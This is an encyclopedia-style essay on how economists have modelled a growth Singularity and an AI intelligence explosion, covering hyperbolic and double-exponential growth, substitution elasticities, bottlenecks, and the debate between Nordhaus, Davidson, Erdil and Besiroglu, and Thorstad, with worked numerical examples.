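# The Singularity as an Economic Scenario: Intelligence Explosions and How Economists Have Treated Them

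## What economists mean by a Singularity and an intelligence explosion

In economics, a Singularity is a hypothetical, lasting acceleration of growth far beyond the rates of the past two centuries, usually caused by artificial intelligence. Output per person in the richest countries has grown at roughly 2% a year for most of that time, through wars and depressions. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* (2015), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus, put into economic terms the hypothesis that this pattern could break. Computing and AI might cross some boundary after which improvements spread through the economy ever faster and growth accelerates sharply.

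An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability that happens because AI improves AI. The idea came from outside economics and is older than the economists' idea of a Singularity. Either event could happen without the other, though writers often treat them as one.

### Where the ideas come from

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".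 Many quotations omit this condition, which Yorick Wilks (2019) restored in a lecture at Gresham College. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. His guess that it would be built from vast artificial neural circuitry has proved more accurate than the date.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the argument into three steps: people will build AI at the human level, then AI more intelligent than any human, and that AI will lead to systems as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Good's reasoning, which bears on the last step, gives a reason to think that each machine can design a better one, but not that the improvements stay large. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor manages 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none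 is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection in economic terms in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. An explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the self-improvement loop depends on an input that AI cannot supply. Good's argument does not support his claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" come.

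The word "singularity" has a different origin. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people know them. Ulam gave the remark one sentence in a long memoir. It concerns technology in general, and he did not record which of the two men chose the word. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to almost any value. The phrase therefore suits an unpredictable future better than a quantity that shoots upwards. Von Neumann's own essay on the theme, *Can We Survive Technology*, published in Fortune in 1955, warned that the accelerating industrial revolution was running out of the geographical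 and political room that had kept it safe.

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made "singularity" a label in 1983, and the term has since gained more meanings. Chalmers sorts them by strictness. In the loose sense, a singularity is any technological change so rapid that its consequences are unpredictable, which is close to Ulam's remark. In Chalmers's core sense, it is Good's mechanism, in which machines design better machines. In the strictest sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. None of these definitions involves economic output.

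### Capability, technology and output

A forecast of an economic Singularity usually combines claims about three quantities: the capability of AI systems, the level of technology across the whole economy, and measured output. Researchers track capability with measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many tests, or the length of the tasks that a system can complete. Technology here means everything that lets the same workers and machines produce more. Output is measured as gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of all final goods and services. Good argued only for an explosion in capability, which does not by itself imply faster GDP growth.

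AI capability may rise too narrowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that help AI research from the broader ones that most paid work requires. A system could become very good at finding faster ways to train its successors while improving little at nursing or engineering. As one measure of progress within AI, they estimate that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. World output grew roughly 3% a year over the same period.

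Even broadly capable AI has to work with other inputs. A building firm might need ten hours of design and ten hours of manual work for each house, and be unable to substitute one for the other. If AI does all the design instantly and for free, the firm can build twice as many houses with the same total hours. Spread over ten years, that doubling adds about 7% a year to the firm's growth, but after that even a millionfold improvement in AI design adds nothing. Manual work has become the bottleneck, an input that nothing can replace and that limits output however abundant the other inputs become.

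The use of AI also lags behind its abilities. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable if AI could do a researcher's job at the same cost, but firms may still employ people because the technology spreads slowly or the law requires human workers. Statisticians value goods at market prices, so a service that AI makes almost free can shrink as a share of spending. Further improvements to it then have little effect on measured growth, however much they benefit its users.

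A Singularity also doesn't require an intelligence explosion. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that machines able to replace workers in ordinary production would raise growth dramatically even if no machine improved its own design, because the machines could build more of themselves. They find the effect of automating research alone less certain. An economist can therefore expect a Singularity while rejecting Good's argument, or accept the argument and still expect unremarkable GDP growth for decades.

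### Growth rates, shares and substitution

Small differences in growth rates lead to enormous differences in output over time. Output that grows by 2% a year doubles in about 35 years and is seven times larger after a century. At 20% a year, it doubles in under four years and is about 83 million times larger after a century. For modest rates, dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the approximate doubling time in years.

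Economists split growth in output into the part that comes from using more inputs and the part that comes from using them better. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, while capital (the stock of machines and buildings) grows by 3% and hours worked grow by 1%. Economists weight each input's growth by its share of national income. If a third of income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers, capital contributes 1 percentage point of growth and labour about 0.7. The remaining 1.3 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), also called multifactor productivity in American statistics. TFP is the usual stand-in for technological progress, but because it is calculated as a remainder, it also includes errors in measuring everything else.

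The two fractions in that calculation are the capital share and the labour share. Nicholas Kaldor observed in 1957 that, over long periods in industrial economies, the labour share stays roughly constant and output per person grows at a roughly constant rate. These regularities are known as the Kaldor facts, and Trammell and Korinek treat them as the baseline that transformative AI would break. They also point out that this baseline is recent. Growth accelerated at the Industrial Revolution, and steady exponential growth looks like an anomaly against the much longer record before it, so the Kaldor facts need not continue to hold.

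Whether AI could end it depends heavily on how easily machines can replace people. The standard measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms raise the number of machines per worker when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to machines. Suppose that relative wages rise by 10%. If the elasticity is 0.5, firms use about 5% more machines per worker. Because wages have risen by more than the number of machines per worker, workers' total income rises by about 5% relative to that of capital owners. If the elasticity is 2, firms use about 20% more machines per worker, and labour's relative income falls by about 8%. If it is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the shares of income going to labour and capital do not change.

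Economists call capital and labour gross complements when the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, and gross substitutes when it is above one. A society can reinvest its output in more machines but cannot produce more workers that way. If the two are gross complements, each machine added to a fixed supply of workers raises output by less than the last, and labour remains the bottleneck. If they are gross substitutes, adding machines can sustain growth by itself. Trammell and Korinek read the evidence as showing an elasticity of at most one today. They use the term "transformative AI" only for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

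### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

In every accelerating path in this debate, the growth rate rises with the level of whatever is growing. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation that most recent models use, dA/dt = kAʳ. Here A is that level (of capability, technology or output), dA/dt is its increase per unit of time, and k is a constant. The exponent r sets the strength of the feedback, so that when A is 1% higher, its next increase is r% larger.

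When r equals 1, the growth rate is constant and the path is exponential. When r is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero as the level rises. When r is above 1, the growth rate rises with the level, and the path is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

The arithmetic is easiest when r equals 2, so that the growth rate is proportional to the level. Suppose the level starts at 1 and grows at 2% a year. After t years, it is 1/(1 − 0.02t). The level first doubles at year 25, when the growth rate has also doubled, to 4%. The next doubling therefore takes half as long, 12.5 years, and the one after that takes 6.25 years. These intervals add up to 50 years, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 50, when the denominator reaches zero.

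Chalmers quotes the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's description of a "speed explosion" with the same structure. If computing speed doubles with every two years of work by its designers, and the designers are programs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so the whole series takes four years.

Ord thinks recent modelling has neglected double-exponential growth, which lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. The growth rate itself grows exponentially, so it eventually passes any fixed percentage, but the level is finite at every date. All three paths in the table start at a level of 1 with growth of 2% a year, and on the double-exponential path the growth rate doubles every 25 years. The percentages in the table are instantaneous growth rates.

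| Year | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) |
| 25 | 1.6 (2%) | 2.1 (4%) | 2.0 (4%) |
| 37.5 | 2.1 (2%) | 3.7 (5.7%) | 4.0 (8%) |
| 45 | 2.5 (2%) | 6.0 (7%) | 10 (20%) |
| 49 | 2.7 (2%) | 8.0 (7.8%) | 50 (100%) |
| 50 | 2.7 (2%) | 8.7 (8%) | infinite |
| 100 | 7.4 (2%) | about 50,000 (32%) | none |

For the first 25 years, the two accelerating paths are nearly identical, with the double-exponential slightly ahead. An observer with realistic data from that period could not determine which path the economy was on. Twenty-five years later, the double-exponential is still below nine, while the other path has no finite value. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence for an infinity ahead, and choosing between the curves requires an account of the mechanism. Ord argues that for AI research, much depends on how short each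 round of improvement can become.

Writers define "intelligence explosion" differently. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capability that reaches infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" when AI progress speeds up while outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stay fixed. By these definitions, AI on a double-exponential path with fixed inputs would show self-sustaining acceleration but not an intelligence explosion, even though its capability would be exploding in the ordinary sense of the word. Most other writers, including Good, use the broader meaning, so it is the one to assume unless an author says otherwise.

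The exponent r also determines how long growth takes to become infinite. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) surveys models ranging from conceptual sketches to full growth theory and concludes that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. That is right about the eventual shape, but slight increasing returns can go several generations without producing anything unusual. If growth starts at 2% a year, it becomes infinite after 50 years when r is 2, 100 years when r is 1.5, and 500 years when r is 1.1.

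### How to read a model's infinity

The formula's prediction of infinite output at the end of year 50 need not be taken literally. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects the modelled quantity to become infinite; they expect the model to stop matching reality before then. Chalmers notes that the known laws of physics, or even just a finite supply of energy, rule out repeating the process indefinitely. Output also faces more ordinary limits. One day before the end of year 50, the formula gives an economy 18,250 times its original size and twice as large as the day before, but power stations take years to build.

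A formula can be useful even if it fails at its extreme. Exponential growth has a milder form of the same defect. An animal population may grow exponentially for many generations and then level off as food runs short, but biologists do not consider it a mistake to describe the early growth as exponential. On Ord's account, modellers claim that a hyperbola might fit some substantial stretch of the path better than an equally simple alternative, and explain why growth is speeding up. He adds that a hyperbola will probably fail sooner than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level. In the worked example, a hyperbola that breaks down at year 45 has already reached a level of ten, which steady growth of 2% would take 115 years to reach.

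Physicists often treat a singularity in a model as a sign that something left out of the equations must become dominant before that point. In economics, the candidates include energy, land, regulation, and work that only people can do or that customers want only people to do. When these factors become dominant matters more than the date at which the formula reaches infinity. An economy that leaves the hyperbola at year 30 has reached growth of 5% and is two and a half times its original size. That growth would be extraordinary for a rich country, but countries catching up have grown that fast. If the economy stays on the curve for another fifteen years, growth reaches 20%. The formula is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to predict when the economy will leave the curve.

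### Thresholds, and what would make the scenario credible

Economists pick a threshold growth rate because a literal infinity is no use as a test. Nordhaus dates the Singularity to the point where growth passes 20% a year, and he tested national accounts for signs that the economy was heading there. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, set the threshold for world output at 30% a year, about ten times its recent pace, and later work has often kept that figure. At 30%, output doubles roughly every two years and eight months. Both thresholds are conventions, but they are too high for an improvement on the scale of electricity or the computer to reach. The acceleration must also last, so a single exceptional year, such as a small country has when it first pumps oil, does not count.

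The choice between the 20% and 30% thresholds matters more on some growth paths than on others. On the table's hyperbolic path, growth passes 20% at year 45 and 30% twenty months later, while on the double-exponential path the two dates are about fifteen years apart. Evidence against 30% growth is also not necessarily evidence for 2% growth, because growth could fall between the two. Growth of 8% a year across the rich world would double incomes every nine years and upend public finances, pensions and the labour market, but it would not be a Singularity by either definition.

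Calling the scenario credible is a weaker claim than calling it probable. A credible scenario first needs a coherent mechanism, in which each link from AI research to output follows from the previous one without assuming the result. Second, it needs plausible parameter values, because the same equation can produce growth that dies out or explodes depending on numbers such as r or the elasticity of substitution, which are measurable in principle. Third, it needs signs in the data, meaning some quantity that would already be changing if the mechanism were at work. Good described the beginnings of a mechanism but gave no parameter values, while fitting a hyperbola to historical figures provides parameters but doesn't by itself explain what drives the growth.

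Signs in the data need the most careful interpretation because they appear late on an accelerating path. Ten years into the hyperbolic example, growth has risen from 2% to 2.5%, a change that an ordinary business cycle would hide. Halfway to the date when the example reaches infinity, growth is still only 4%. Steady GDP growth can therefore be strong evidence against a Singularity within a few years but weak evidence against one a generation away. This is a reason to also look at measures closer to the source of the acceleration, such as capital's share of income or the speed of AI research.

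## Why macroeconomics neglected the scenario, and the charge that it is speculation

Growth economists had the tools to study a Singularity long before they used them to do so. Growth theory routinely uses equations in which growth depends on the level already reached. Economists who came to the subject late remarked on how little their colleagues had done with such equations, but they meant different things by this.

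### Two complaints about neglect

In a 2015 working paper, which a journal published in 2021, Nordhaus wrote that there was "remarkably little writing on Singularity in the modern macroeconomic literature". He was referring to growth that keeps accelerating, an idea that he said had come up only "occasionally as a curiosity". He did not think economists had ignored machines, and he traced worries about displaced workers back more than two centuries. He gave no count of publications, so his claim about the literature rests on his own knowledge of the field.

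In a footnote about Sandberg's survey of singularity models, Trammell and Korinek made a narrower point, about the models' content rather than their number. They wrote that most of the models do not explain how AI would fit into standard economic models to produce the results claimed, and their own review fills that gap.

The survey supports them. Sandberg sorted the word "singularity" into nine meanings, from accelerating change to infinite progress in finite time, and reviewed the mathematics available for each. Several of the models with explosive growth came from economists or demographers, but they describe populations and ideas and don't include AI. In one, growth can explode even with a fixed population, provided that past discoveries and capital together contribute enough to research. Its equations don't specify what kind of machine would make capital so useful to researchers, or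 what would happen to wages. Sandberg's survey was also finally published outside economics, as a chapter of *The Transhumanist Reader*, a 2013 anthology on the human future.

Across the versions of their review, Trammell and Korinek changed their account of the profession less than their account of AI. They write that economists "have begun to engage earnestly" with the transformative possibilities in the September 2025 version and in both earlier ones, so the sentence does not date that change to 2025. The longest version has an October 2020 cover from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and a text dated February 2023. In it, they add that most studies of the economics of AI had dealt with its "most immediate, moderate, and likely impacts", such as marketing, statistical discrimination and regional inequality. By the time the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued the review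 in October 2023, they had dropped that remark and added pages on large language models. In the September 2025 version, they discuss the possible near arrival of systems that automate essentially all work. They also promise to synthesise "the most influential papers" rather than the explorations in general. The literature may have become too large for a single review, though the 2025 text is also much shorter.

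### Keynes, Simon and machines that match people

Two famous economists had written about machines and abundance much earlier, and neither predicted that growth would accelerate. In his 1930 essay "Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren", John Maynard Keynes asked readers to suppose that people would be eight times better off in a hundred years. That requires growth of only 2.1% a year, roughly what the richest countries have had. Keynes thought this would solve the problem of scarcity and leave people wondering what to do with their leisure. Nordhaus remarks that, with the hundred years nearly over, people show no sign of having had enough goods or leisure.

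Herbert Simon came much closer to the modern scenario. He was both a pioneer of computer science and a leading economist, a combination Nordhaus considers unique in this debate. In *The Shape of Automation* (1965), Simon called himself a "technological radical" and predicted that within his own time computers would be able to do anything a person can. Yet he expected only "a continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity".

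His argument used the factor price frontier, the rule that under competition the price of a good equals the cost of the labour and capital that go into it. Suppose a good sells for $100 and takes two hours of labour at $30 an hour plus $40 of capital costs. Automation cuts the labour to an hour and a half, so at the old wage the good costs $85 to make. Firms competing for workers and capital bid up wages or interest rates until the cost is back at $100. Simon assumed that the supply of capital expands easily and the supply of labour does not, so interest rates stay nearly constant. The wage therefore rises to $40, and workers receive the whole gain.

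Nordhaus accepts the frontier but not Simon's use of it. Simon assumed that capital's share of national income was nearly constant. Nordhaus calls this a mistake, and Simon's analysis could not deal with an economy in which that share keeps rising. Simon's own premise that a machine can do anything a worker can do leads to such an economy, because firms can then make the good without labour and the fixed number of workers no longer limits output. Nordhaus concludes that productivity would then probably "greatly accelerate".

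Trammell and Korinek, who date the forecast to 1960, write of "Simon's failed prediction". His forecast about capability failed, while his forecast about productivity came true. But computers could not do everything that people do, so the record doesn't test his belief that human-level machines would leave growth steady. In Trammell and Korinek's account, the failure shows that no one can count on transformative effects by any given date, and economists therefore studied smaller effects that were more likely.

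The methods of those studies also kept their estimates small. Economists looked at the applications of AI already in sight in particular industries, at spending on AI research, or at earlier technologies such as broadband. Trammell and Korinek object that research spending can be a poor guide to a technology's consequences, just as the cost of the Manhattan Project was a poor guide to the importance of the atomic bomb. Comparing AI with broadband also rules out from the start the possibility that AI might resemble the Industrial Revolution. In the boldest consultancy report they knew of, published by Accenture in 2016, the "transformative effect on growth" was a doubling of growth rates in developed countries up to 2035.

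### Why growth theorists ruled explosions out

Growth theory had little room for acceleration. Nordhaus noted that the standard models of macroeconomics assume steady growth of productivity and income, and theorists had chosen these models partly because they reproduce the Kaldor facts. Forecasters made the same assumption. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) looked at papers that project world output to 2100. He found that most simply assume technology improves at a constant exponential rate, and often take the number of workers from United Nations projections, so the long-run growth they forecast follows directly from their assumptions.

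Economists did build models in which growth explodes. In the 1980s and 1990s, Paul Romer and others developed endogenous growth theory, in which an economy produces its own technology by spending on research. Nordhaus gives a simplified version in which the new knowledge found each year equals the resources devoted to invention, raised to some power β. If β is 1.2, doubling the resources yields 2.3 times as much new knowledge. Knowledge raises output, output pays for more research, and the growth rate rises without limit. Empirical economists never took this possibility seriously, because productivity growth had not accelerated and because a β above one means that research has no diminishing returns. Charles Jones disputed that assumption in papers published in 1995, and most later growth theory follows him.

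Yet steady growth needs an equally special assumption. In most endogenous growth models, a parameter must have exactly the right value for growth to stay exponential. If it is slightly too high, growth explodes, and if it is slightly too low, growth dies away. Davidson describes this as the knife-edge problem, and Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of such models has it. The most promising solution Davidson found is a 2020 model by Pietro Peretto, in which new firms enter the market at just the rate needed to dilute research spending and keep growth constant. But this requires the number of firms to grow faster than the population, and in the model, banning new firms would send output to infinity. After reviewing these models, Davidson was more inclined to see the past century's steady growth as a passing phase.

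Some theorists excluded explosions by definition. Sandberg observed that, in published models, theorists usually seemed to choose equations for knowledge that prevent "unrealistic" explosive growth, and he quoted a 2007 paper that does so openly. Under that paper's test, a model is plausible only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and does not start from zero at any finite date in the past. In the feedback equation from the previous section, an exponent r above one fails the first condition, and an r below one fails the second. Only r equal to one passes, so the paper concludes that knowledge must grow exponentially. Sandberg objected, much as Ord later did, that a model can be useful without holding for all time.

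Readers who took the word "singularity" to mean a literal infinity could dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. The idea also came from outside economics. Its most prominent advocates in 2015 were computer scientists such as Hans Moravec and popular writers such as Ray Kurzweil, whose case, as Nordhaus wrote, contained no explicit economic analysis. Their case rested on the falling cost of computation, which by Nordhaus's figures dropped 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. He replied that "the economy does not run on bits alone," because people also need food, energy and houses, which even free computation would not necessarily make plentiful. He warned economists that his account of the computer scientists' ideas would probably read to them like science fiction. Many economists at the time were worried about slow growth instead. Robert Gordon was arguing that the great inventions were running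 out, and Lawrence Summers was arguing that weak demand could hold growth down for years.

### What "speculation" can mean

Computer scientists have voiced the same suspicion. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence complained of "a tendency … to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research". A critic who calls the scenario speculative may mean that nobody has specified how it would happen, that the key numbers lack evidence, that it extrapolates beyond all experience, or that no observation could count against it. Some of these objections can apply to the scenario even if others do not.

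The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, directs most of them at the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In a footnote he sets aside the "weaker economic claims" that Nordhaus examined, which he considers highly contentious but worth serious thought. His critique therefore applies to forecasts of an economic Singularity only when they rely on an intelligence explosion, and a Singularity can come about without one.

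Thorstad makes a strong case that the scenario lacks a mechanism. Chalmers had proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He supported this by contrasting Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, and cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Besides, many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still could not have designed a computer. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a more detailed account, in which the rate of improvement equals the design effort applied to an AI divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort each further improvement takes. In one of his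 models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and becomes infinite after eighteen. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect recalcitrance to stay low. One was that the first computer emulation of a human brain would have many obvious inefficiencies to remove. Thorstad grants this, but the first improvements to a new machine are weak evidence about much later ones.

The economists' mechanism is different and more fully worked out. In the idea-based theory Davidson favours, more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so growth accelerated. This loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when families in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they grew wealthier. AI systems that could replace workers would restore it, because an economy can turn output into more AI systems. The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on "Could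 Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?"*, called Davidson's report thought-provoking and balanced.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review written at the research institute Epoch AI, describe three routes to growth of 30% a year:

- AI workers speed up technological progress, which pays for more AI workers.
- The AI workforce expands so fast that output explodes even if technology stands still.
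- Firms automate a large part of all work within a few years, which lifts output in a single surge.

Each of these mechanisms is stated in equations that a critic can check. They all assume AI that can replace people in most or all work, but give no reason to expect such AI by a particular date.

The second charge concerns the numbers in those equations. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by American regulators. In the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. The productivity of research to keep up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the industry made up for this with more researchers and money. If improving AI is similar, each step towards greater intelligence will require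 more research than the last.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the same kind of evidence into their model. Estimates for the whole American economy imply that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by only about 25%. But in an economy with AI workers, investment can double both the machines and the workforce. If that doubles output at a given level of technology, the 25% gain in technology brings output to two and a half times its original level, and growth accelerates. Growth still accelerates as long as doubling machines and workers alone raises output by at least about 60%. Output can therefore explode even if ideas become much harder to find. This does not rebut Thorstad, because he was writing about the intelligence of machines that improve themselves, while Erdil and Besiroglu were writing about an economy that builds more machines.

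Their second route is easier to test with numbers. They find that even without technological progress, growth exceeds 30% a year if an AI worker costs little enough to build. They put that cost at about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and a rough estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that price, growth this fast requires the economy to save and invest about 20% of its output, a rate that Western countries have often reached. But if an AI worker needs ten times as much hardware, which is well within the uncertainty about how much computation a brain performs, the same formula gives a required saving rate of 100%. Cheaper chips would lower that rate, but the calculation holds chip prices constant.

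How much bottlenecks limit growth also depends on the numbers. Thorstad points out that if nine tenths of the steps in an algorithm can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Erdil and Besiroglu have a formula that covers this case and milder ones. The formula assumes that people must still do a fraction f of all tasks, that everything else becomes unlimited, and that workers move to the remaining tasks. Output can then rise by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks and is below one. The table applies this formula, and its column for zero elasticity extends their figures to Thorstad's case.

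| Tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 1/3 | σ ≈ 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times | 89 times | 36,000 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 32 times | 3,200 times |
| 25% | 4 times | 8 times | 128 times |

Thorstad's tenfold limit is the entry for 10% with no substitution. Erdil and Besiroglu consider 5% to 10% and an elasticity near 0.7 realistic, at least for work that customers want people to do, and conclude that such bottlenecks would not prevent explosive growth. They say even their pessimistic case, an eightfold rise, would qualify if it came within a decade. That standard is generous to the scenario, because at 30% a year an eightfold rise would end in less than eight years, which is a boom rather than a lasting acceleration. A 3,200-fold rise would take three decades at that rate. Nobody has measured the elasticity for an economy in which machines do most of the work.

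Thorstad also argues that intelligence may grow far more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. But this result depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains the same number of points each year multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor each year. Thorstad invited his opponents to propose a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues use two measures of capability published since he wrote, the Epoch Capabilities Index and the length of task a system can complete, and warn that both have flaws.

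**Extrapolation.** No recorded growth rate for the world economy comes close to 30% a year. Thorstad argues that claims with a low prior probability need strong evidence. His cautionary example is a 1960 paper in which Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it would become infinite in 2026. Fertility fell instead, and the projections Thorstad cites show population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

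The main question is whether the prior probability is low. Davidson agrees that the past 150 years of steady growth at the technological frontier are strong evidence about the near future. But growth has risen greatly over the past ten thousand years, and someone who distrusts every theory of why has little ground for ruling out another rise. Davidson calls this attitude the "ignorance story". His own theory also explains why von Foerster's forecast failed: the fall in fertility that stopped the population explosion also stopped growth from accelerating. An AI workforce would not go through this demographic transition, though it could meet limits of its own.

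Davidson also looked for expert opinion. In the most comprehensive survey of growth to 2100 that he could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year. The survey gave them only twentieth-century figures and had no question about explosive growth, and they rated their own expertise at about six out of ten. Their answers probably reflect the neglect of the subject as well as a judgement on it. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that a forecast of explosive growth takes economic models beyond the conditions in which anyone has validated them. Neither forecast is safe, because a forecast of steady growth in a world where machines can do all the work also goes beyond those conditions.

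The last charge, that the scenario has no testable signs, is the weakest. Nordhaus proposed his tests so that economists could keep "a running scoreboard" of whether growth was accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues derive a threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and measurements of AI research could show whether it has been met. Critics can already point out that no part of the economy is growing explosively, an objection Davidson lists. Some writers reply that an explosion might give little warning, in which case the absence of signs would be weaker evidence against it.

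A defender can, however, make the claim untestable by switching to a different measure. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth by measured world output, and they think it unlikely that statisticians would miss it. Counting free online content, a known omission from the accounts, would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth between 1995 and 2014. But they also say that if output failed to explode because people insisted on services from other people, explosive growth might still appear in energy use, chip production or military strength. That may be true, and it matters for other reasons, but evidence for it would not support the forecast about output.

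### The odds their authors gave

Davidson wrote his report to check a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, his colleague at Open Philanthropy. She had estimated a roughly 50% chance by 2050, and roughly 80% by 2100, of AI that raises world growth to 20–30% a year. Davidson asked whether economics gave good reason to dismiss such figures and concluded that it did not. He called explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". He also found stagnation highly plausible, because slower population growth will slow growth in the number of researchers. Erdil and Besiroglu report that he tentatively gave explosive growth this century a 30% chance if someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

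Erdil and Besiroglu think it unlikely that slow automation, the difficulty of making AI behave as intended, or errors in official statistics would block explosive growth, and very unlikely that unexpectedly hard research would. They take regulation more seriously, though they expect it would need lasting global coordination. They warn against multiplying these estimates as if they were independent, since several depend on the same elasticity of substitution. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at "about even".

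In their October 2023 version, Trammell and Korinek cited Erdil and Besiroglu as giving about 50% to a tenfold increase in growth if human-level AI arrives this century. In the revised text of 2024, the even odds are for both the automation and the growth that follows. The probability of explosive growth given the automation would then be at least as high, and higher if the automation is uncertain. These percentages are the authors' judgements after weighing the arguments, not results from a growth model, and Trammell and Korinek decline to give any of their own.

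Thorstad gives no percentage either, but thinks it should be low until advocates produce much better evidence. He stood by his critique in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview Into AI Safety recorded in October 2025. According to the programme notes, he would rather see effort go to poverty, disease and rising authoritarianism than to "speculative far-future scenarios". This is partly a claim about priorities, and someone could accept it and still think the scenario has a fair chance of happening.

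### The literature since 2017

There were exceptions to this neglect even before many economists turned to AI. In 2001, the economist Robin Hanson put machine intelligence into a standard growth model. In Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, output grows by 4.3% a year until machines become cheap enough to do most jobs, and then by about 40% a year, roughly the pace of progress in computer hardware. Trammell and Korinek base part of their analysis on his argument.

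In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. They derived conditions under which automated research would produce a singularity, and also showed that a few essential tasks that resist automation could keep growth ordinary even when machines do nearly everything else. Their framework thus contained both the case for explosive growth and the main economic objection to it. Cunningham and colleagues trace the economics of self-improving AI to this work and to Davidson's 2023 model of how computing power and automation reinforce each other.

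By September 2026, the subject had an institutional home, the new Elasticity Institute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has nine authors, all members of the institute, who hold posts at universities including Stanford, Yale, Columbia and MIT, or at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Two review articles, one by Trammell and Korinek and one by Charles Jones, had already appeared, as had a general theory of feedback between technologies that Davidson and others published in 2026.

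Publications on the scenario are hard to count, partly because economists use different terms for it. Trammell and Korinek generally avoid the word "singularity", since authors use it in so many ways. They write instead of "Type I" explosions, in which growth rises without limit, and "Type II" explosions, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. A search for "singularity", Nordhaus's term, would miss much of the work they review. Citations are a rough substitute. EconPapers, an index of economics research, lists 67 for Nordhaus's working paper and 44 for his journal article. Some works may appear in both lists, so the total is at most 111 over about a decade, and a work can cite him without being about accelerating growth. These figures are compatible with his complaint but cannot confirm it, because they count only later work.

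Reference lists suggest that much of the theory is recent. Of the ten works that Cunningham and colleagues cite for their definitions, six date from 2023 or later, and one of the others is Good's essay of 1965. Authors tend to cite recent work, so this count somewhat overstates the growth. Still, "remarkably little" is no longer a fair description of the theory, although much of it is in working papers and institute reports rather than journals. The data lag behind the theory. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithms improve inside AI companies, how those companies divide their research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of their technical advances AI systems already produce.

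## What the long history of growth shows

World economic growth has sped up at least twice, once with the spread of farming and again with the Industrial Revolution. The evidence relies on early figures that a few scholars estimated from old censuses, archaeology and a good deal of inference.

### Growth before and after farming

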